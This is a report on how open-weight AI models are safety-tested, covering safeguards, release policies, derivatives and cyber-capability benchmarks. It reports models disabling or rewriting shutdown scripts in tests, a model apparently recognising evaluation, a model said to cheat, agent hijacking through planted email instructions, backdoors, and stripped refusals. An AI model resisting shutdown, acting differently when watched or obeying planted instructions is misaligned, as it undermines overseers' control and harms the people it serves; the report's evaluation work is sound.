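# Safety and security evaluation of open-weight models, and whether national origin should matter

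## Open-weight models and the risks evaluators look for

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, modify and run. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models from China, and Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss models from the United States. Closed models stay on computers their owners control, and the public can use them only through an app or a programming interface. Publishing the weights changes what can go wrong with a model and what testers have to look for. It has also raised the political question of whether a model should be treated differently because of the country its developer answers to. That dispute is now mostly about Chinese models, which Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies have built into their products, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*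 (Smalley, 2026).

### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and their final values hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input.

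A model's weights can be quite portable. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters, most of them stored in 4.25 bits each. The file is 60.8 GiB and fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but anyone can download the result for the cost of the bandwidth. Other models are much bigger and take a good deal more hardware to run. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has about a trillion.

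Someone who has the weights can run the model without permission, inspect its internal activity, and publish an altered copy. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on data they choose.

Developers usually keep the training data, training code and development records private. OpenAI's card describes the data as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous biological material. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Neither description would let an outsider check whether the data included a particular document. Because developers withhold so much, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "open-weight" rather than "open source" for most of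 these releases. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and only the code needed to run them. More rarely, developers also release the training data and code, as the BigScience project did with BLOOM.

Evaluators can examine an open-weight model in any way they can devise, but they mostly have to rely on the developer's word for who trained it, on what data, and what has changed since.

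### Hosted services, self-hosting and two kinds of safeguard

Most people use a model as a hosted service, sending text through an app or an application programming interface (API) to servers that the company controls and getting an answer back. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on one's own or rented hardware. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through its own API and instead points users to common open programs such as vLLM and Ollama, which run the model on a cloud account or a machine the user manages. Airbnb also self-hosts, running customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, as the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

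The choice between the two determines which safeguards apply. DeepSeek has described the safeguards on its own service in some detail. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's query against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt listing eleven safety standards. These cover weapons, self-harm and privacy, and one requires compliance with local policies and laws. V3 checks the answer against the standards, and the result determines whether the system retracts it.

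None of this machinery is in the R1 download, because it is a system-level safeguard, which a service runs around a model. The download does include the model-level safeguard, meaning whatever tendency to refuse harmful requests training has put into the weights. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who deploys R1 build a similar review system, and OpenAI gives gpt-oss users much the same advice in its model card. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that sorts content by safety rules, for people who want to build their own filters. These filters are optional, so a busy company may never install one, and a criminal has no reason to. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its user to disable.

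Model-level safeguards are weak in a different way, because whoever holds the weights can train them away. Even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes wears down a model's refusals by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

A test of DeepSeek's app and a test of the downloaded R1 weights evaluate different things, even if both write-ups are labeled "DeepSeek-R1".

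### No recall, and no view of what users do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar flaw, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to. Repositories such as Hugging Face, which host most open models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have already saved or reposted still work.

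The developer also can't see how a model is used after its weights are released. A company that runs a hosted service can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues list all of these among the controls lost on release, an admission made somewhat more credible by the fact that one of the two organisations behind their framework sells open-weight models. Governments can't monitor use any better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, found that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Spending figures don't help, because companies can use the models without paying the developers, as Airbnb and DoorDash did.

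Testing before release is therefore especially important, since a mistake at that stage is permanent. Some developers release in stages to give themselves more time to test. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The effects of such mistakes also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

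### Four risks that need different tests

People who call an open-weight model unsafe may be referring to any of four problems. These differ in who causes the harm and who suffers it, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Misuse means that someone uses a model to harm other people, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Evaluators therefore test what the model can do and how hard it is to get past its refusals. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by resources, from ordinary users who copy a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a refusal) to groups with the money and expertise of a developer. Once a skilled team has stripped out a model's safeguards and reposted it, even people with few resources can misuse it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards,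 and report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In agent hijacking, the attacker is someone other than the user. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or an email account, that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf. For example, an agent sorting a company's inbox might open a message containing the line "forward all invoices to this address". If it obeys, it is acting for the sender instead of the company. To test for this, evaluators plant instructions in material the agent will read and count how often it follows them. A good record of refusing dangerous requests is weak evidence that a model will resist hijacking, because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary request.

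A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary use and testing do not reveal and that harms whoever runs the model. If anyone is responsible, it is the developer or someone who altered the weights before they reached the user. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which gives a single bad actor more chances to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is not a claim that anyone has found such behaviour. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, knew of no verified deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system at the end of 2025. A tester looking for a backdoor has to guess an undisclosed trigger or examine the weights.

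Data exposure depends on the service and hardly at all on the model. In April 2025, a House select committee complained that DeepSeek's website and app act as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", CyberScoop reported. To check such a claim, evaluators have to find out where the text goes, who stores it and which government can demand it, which they can't establish by questioning the model.

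Self-hosting removes most of the data exposure. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that running a Chinese model locally or on a trusted cloud significantly mitigates the risk. The House committees, which are far more hostile to these models, agree that hosting them in the United States substantially reduces it. Some risk remains if the model runs on a server rented from a Chinese cloud company.

Self-hosting does not protect against hidden behaviours, because the same weights produce the same behaviour wherever they run. If a model has a hidden behaviour, self-hosting does not entirely remove the risk of data leaks either. A file of weights cannot open a network connection, but an agent with web access can, and a planted tendency to send documents to a stranger would work just as well on the victim's own hardware. Companies and their critics both tend to conflate privacy with backdoors, but self-hosting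 is a good answer only to concerns about privacy.

Governments have set up bodies to do some of this testing. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

### Derivatives, and what "a Chinese model" can mean

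Few open-weight models stay as their developers released them. People create derivative models by fine-tuning them, compressing them to run on cheaper machines, and merging them with one another. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new derivatives there in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Derivatives can inherit their parent's flaws, and fixing the parent later does not fix them unless someone updates them too.

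Distillation also produces derivatives. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so it picks up some of the teacher's abilities without receiving its weights. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. NVIDIA, the American chip company, offers one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on its site, with a notice that NVIDIA did not develop it and the words "Built with Llama".

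Whether that is a Chinese model depends on what the speaker means. They may mean that the developer answers to Chinese law, that the base model came from China, or that the computers running it are there. The three come apart easily:

| Model in use | Developer's jurisdiction | Base model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 through DeepSeek's app | China | Chinese | DeepSeek's service |
| Airbnb's customised Qwen | China (Alibaba), then US (Airbnb) | Chinese | US |
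| R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an American server | China | American | US |
| R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B on an American server | US | American | US |

The model in the last row, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, is American in every column, but it learned from a modified DeepSeek model. Perplexity, an American AI company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, then distilled the result into a 70-billion-parameter Llama. None of the three meanings covers whose outputs a model learned from.

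American models have also influenced Chinese ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add them on purpose. The House committees go much further and argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

"National origin", used strictly, means the developer's jurisdiction. It matters for deliberate backdoors because that jurisdiction's government could pressure the developer to plant one. Inherited flaws come from the base model, and data exposure depends mainly on who runs the servers. A company that bans "Chinese models" without specifying whether it means the developer, the base model or the server operator could reject a Chinese developer's Llama derivative running on company hardware while its staff keep pasting contracts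 into an American-made app that runs on a Chinese cloud.

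## Who tests open-weight models, when, and what goes untested

The developer tests an open-weight model first, and is often the only one to do so before the weights are public. Governments, safety groups and corporate customers mostly test it later, with less information and no power to undo the release. Nobody is responsible for testing the model's derivatives.

### Who can see what

Only the developer can see everything that goes into a model during training. Outsiders want to see it too, because keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that may survive tampering. Casper and colleagues start with training data in their list of 16 open technical problems, which has five groups: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models by tampering with them, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards. The evidence on filtering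 training data is mixed. Several teams have significantly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats this way. One method took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues note that these results are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data developers filtered.

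Before release, the developer can also retrain the model to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models people could already use. This is a sensible test for an open-weight model, since somebody is bound to try the same thing after release.

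Outsiders who test a model before its weights are public usually have to go through the developer's service. Once they have the weights, they can use that service or run the model themselves. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

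Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public API in October 2026, with no funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In one set of tests, Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, and the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. These results apply to DeepSeek's service as it ran that month and may not hold for a downloaded copy.

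The safety organisation Concordia AI found that another DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Companies that host other people's models do not necessarily run their own tests on them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page offering that model to developers, carries the same kind of disclaimer as NVIDIA's page for the distilled Llama. It links to DeepSeek's own model card, so a customer who follows the link is still relying on DeepSeek.

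### What developers publish

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The review also covers a period that began before ChatGPT's release, and it can't show whether American companies do better without a matching count for them.

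Z.ai shows how quickly this can change. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results but, as CAISI noted, none on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Two months later, the GLM-5.3 model card included a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", in which Z.ai reported that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected and gave scores on several benchmarks. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, found the section remarkably open. This is progress, but a high hacking score also helps promote a model, so a developer has less reason to withhold it than a poor refusal rate.

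DeepSeek has moved in the same direction. In 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues complained that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without comparable evaluations. The Chinese journalist 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro-0813 independently that year. Concordia published its assessment on 25 November, almost fifteen weeks after the weights became available to download from Hugging Face on 13 August.

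Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

Western developers of open-weight models have also left gaps in their published safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had a safety framework but had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. The French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, with no further testing of its models' capabilities. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were therefore unusual for an American company as well.

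### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release a model's weights. It will approve hosted use and open-weight release separately, so a model could pass for one and fail for the other. Staff will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area they will place it in one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out:

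| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's "red lines", and committee approval |

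Assessing each area separately makes sense, since a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best available in one dangerous area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will also test candidates for open release without the filters that run on its service, which is how downloaders will first receive them. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss went further because it also covered what a hostile user could make of the model by modifying it after download.

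The committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's teams, including product and operations staff, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, and to state in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for models in the top tier. Outsiders will learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin, but they may not be able to check that finding.

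The policy's red lines also refer to categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which two other Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote together. Concordia also co-wrote Z.ai's framework, so it has influenced how both developers think about risk. This should make their approaches more consistent, but it leaves fewer independent reviewers.

### Eleven days for Kimi K3, two weeks for GLM-5.3

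Some developers now announce a model before publishing its weights, which leaves a short period when testing could still affect the release. Much happened in that period during two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026.

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until the release, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). On 23 July the British and American testing bodies published a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It covered only cyber capabilities, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests: a public benchmark of 41 exploit-writing tasks and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. K3 fell well short of the best closed models but beat GLM-5.2,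 until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Four days later Moonshot published the weights on schedule, all 1.56 terabytes of them, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted.

Moonshot probably couldn't have fixed much in four days. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so serious retraining is slow, and users could have removed any new refusals. Moonshot could have postponed the release, but it had little reason to, because the assessment found K3 well behind closed models already on sale.

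Defenders probably benefited more from the assessment than Moonshot did. K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, so defenders knew that a model capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company would be downloadable within days. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for about two weeks, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds. Concordia works with Z.ai, but Wagner's claim is easy to check and nobody seems to have produced a counterexample.

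Z.ai described three protections for the model: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the download, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from organisations that have over $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

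Repairing software was the most useful thing anyone could do in those two weeks. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws are critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If a maintainer fixes a flaw before the weights are released, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the update. But two weeks is not long, since many organisations take longer just to install updates.

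The delay was also short for an outside assessment. CAISI published its report 22 days after GLM-5.2's release. Z.ai could have found something alarming enough to cancel the release, and that alone made the delay worthwhile. But it had announced the approximate release date before finishing its assessment, so it evidently expected to pass. The weights came out on 28 August.

### Does openness make up for weak testing?

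Supporters of open release reasonably reply that publishing the weights lets far more people test a model than any developer could employ. DeepSeek gives outside inspection as one reason for staying open, and Casper and colleagues say the release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

CAISI's own work suggests that evaluators can test a model more fully when they have its weights. While Moonshot was hosting K3, CAISI and its British partner could run only part of their cyber tests. With GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, CAISI tested general ability, hacking, agent hijacking and safeguards without needing Z.ai's permission. Other researchers who doubt the results can run the public benchmarks on the same weights, and they will still be able to do so in five years, when a closed model may have changed or disappeared.

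But most of this testing happens after release. The results can warn users and help improve the next model, but nobody can recall the current one. People also adopt models faster than anyone can test them. Fangcun finished its tests of V4.1 Flash on 25 October, eight days after the model's release. In its first week, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, just one of the platforms people use to access models. Even though anyone can test an open-weight model, it may still go largely untested. AsiaOne called Fangcun's report unusual because it was a public assessment of a Chinese model's safety controls by a Chinese group.

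### What goes untested

Derivatives are the largest gap in testing. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss alone are "abliterated", meaning someone has deliberately removed their refusals. People who download those know what they are getting, but accidental damage from well-meant fine-tuning is harder to notice, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss it. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Nobody could retest every derivative, but testing the few dozen most popular ones seems feasible.

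Compressed copies can also differ from the model that evaluators tested. Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. To check that compression had not degraded the model much, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. This only shows that the model was still good at science and mathematics. It could refuse fewer harmful requests without either score changing. People who run models at home often compress them further.

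Much safety testing is in English, which leaves a gap because refusals that a model learned mostly in one language may not carry over fully to another. CAISI describes its 30 malicious cyber requests in some detail but does not say which language they were in. Casper and colleagues point out that developers also have to filter training data in many languages, and that a filter effective in English may miss the same material in others.

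Test results also go out of date. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In August DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813, which has almost the same name but different weights, so the April results may not apply to it. Even when the weights stay the same, a model can become more dangerous as people build better tools around it. A company that adopted a model two years ago may rely on a test from before those tools existed. Even recent results may be misleading. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

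Developers have no shared standard for deciding when a model is safe to release, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues compared practice in several jurisdictions as of July 2025. The European Union had a voluntary code that advised developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded an earlier order on safety standards and reporting, which left voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. China's rules also applied to both kinds of model, but they dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour. The United Kingdom had a government institute to test advanced models but no specific framework for open-weight ones. International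 talks had produced no common position.

DeepSeek and Z.ai have since written their frameworks, but a developer's own framework does not solve this problem and may spread it. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with models already available, a baseline that Petropoulos and colleagues criticise as a moving target. DeepSeek's tiers rely on a similar comparison, so when Moonshot published K3, it raised the level of hacking ability that a future DeepSeek model can have and still count as L1, the tier that needs no committee approval.

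## Measuring dangerous capabilities

DeepSeek's tiers depend on knowing which open-weight model is best at hacking and how far it trails the closed models. Several groups now measure this, and they know more about models' hacking ability than about any other dangerous capability, partly because it is easy to score. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or it doesn't, and evaluators can test one safely on a simulated network.

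### Setting up the test

An evaluator first has to get the model running properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends, and its check against Z.ai's published scores also helped to rule out set-up mistakes. Z.ai has a prompt for mathematics problems that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model without making any obvious error.

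Hacking takes many steps, so the evaluator then turns the model into an agent. CAISI used a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next.

The evaluator also has to decide when to stop. For a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, which would use up a plain token budget very quickly, so CAISI counted output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. For exploit-writing tasks, CAISI set a limit of 300 messages each.

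Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is, so CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on American closed models when it tested their capabilities. The downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place.

### Browser flaws and a simulated company

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. This is similar to the position of an attacker who studies a security update to target people who haven't installed it.

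ExploitBench gives models credit for partial success through 16 capability flags, which mark stages on the way to a full exploit. Early flags cover reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. Later ones cover reading and writing memory at will, then taking control of what the program does next. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures across all 41 flaws, so a model could score 30% without fully exploiting any of them.

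"The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a long attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Because each step depends on the ones before it, a model that can't do the fifth step will get no further, even if it is good at the other 31.

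### Pooling the scores

Models can rank differently on different benchmarks. In late 2025, CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's gpt-oss on two hacking benchmarks. Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%) but lower on Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). Averaging the percentages would be crude because some benchmarks are much harder than others, and evaluators don't run every model on every benchmark.

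CAISI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A model 400 points weaker has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. Each 400-point difference changes the odds of success by a factor of ten, so the change in percentage depends on the stronger model's success rate. On a task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and the weaker model still succeeds about 47% of the time.

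CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability estimate, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty estimate. This allows CAISI to compare models that took different sets of tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

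The drawback is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which implies that the better model has the better chance on every task. Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss don't fit that pattern. A pooled score summarizes general hacking ability reasonably well, but it can hide a particular strength that matters a great deal to an attacker.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In CAISI's July 2026 report, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the ExploitBench flags, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the hacking puzzles, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

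Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, scoring 32% on ExploitBench to GLM-5.2's 24%. GLM-5.2's score was more than two points higher than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain why, so small differences on this benchmark probably shouldn't count for much. On The Last Ones, the average step reached was 17 for K3, 11 for GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

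K3 earned all its ExploitBench credit for partial progress. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

Both of K3's headline results leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose that K3 really could produce a full exploit for 5% of flaws like these. It would still fail on all 41 about 12% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 41 times). The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. Treating each task as an independent try with the same chance of success gives these exact intervals:

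| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| K3, full exploits: 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 8.6% |
| K3, whole network: 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| A leading closed model, whole network: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The first row shows that K3 was clearly far behind the best closed models at writing full exploits for V8, though the interval doesn't apply to other software. The network result is much less precise, since K3 might succeed almost half the time or hardly ever, and its interval overlaps with the closed model's. The average number of steps is better evidence that K3 was weaker, because it uses information from all ten attempts, including the failures.

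Attackers may not need a reliable model. If K3's true success rate is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, that chance is about 2.5%, and if it is at the top, success is almost certain. But real victims may notice the failed attempts.

K3's pooled score is also less certain than other models' scores, because UK AISI and CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in one browser engine, which is a narrow basis for judging a model's general hacking ability.

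### GLM-5.3

Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Z.ai also reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, just ahead of the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

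Government evaluators have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is a large advance in cyber capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment of 17 September 2026 found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their own tests found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model's ability to develop exploit code and announced on 30 October that it had more than doubled the previous model's performance, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

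The security research company Irregular has tested all three models on longer attacks. Its researchers build each scenario by studying a real incident, mapping the attacker's choices, and creating a new network where a similar attack is possible. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that they keep the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to carry the attack through, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified solve.

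Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios and refused none. In those three, it broke in through an application, built connections between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. Irregular counted a scenario as complete if the model finished it at least once, so the result shows that the model can sometimes complete an entire scenario, but not how often. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of the scenarios.

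### How far behind closed models?

Evaluators often measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The 4–7 month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, ranging from those suitable for a data analyst to those that typically need more than ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

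The research group Epoch AI combines hacking benchmarks into an index of its own. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index but stood where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. On its index of general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January. CAISI names the closest closed model instead of giving a lag, but the release dates imply one:

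| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
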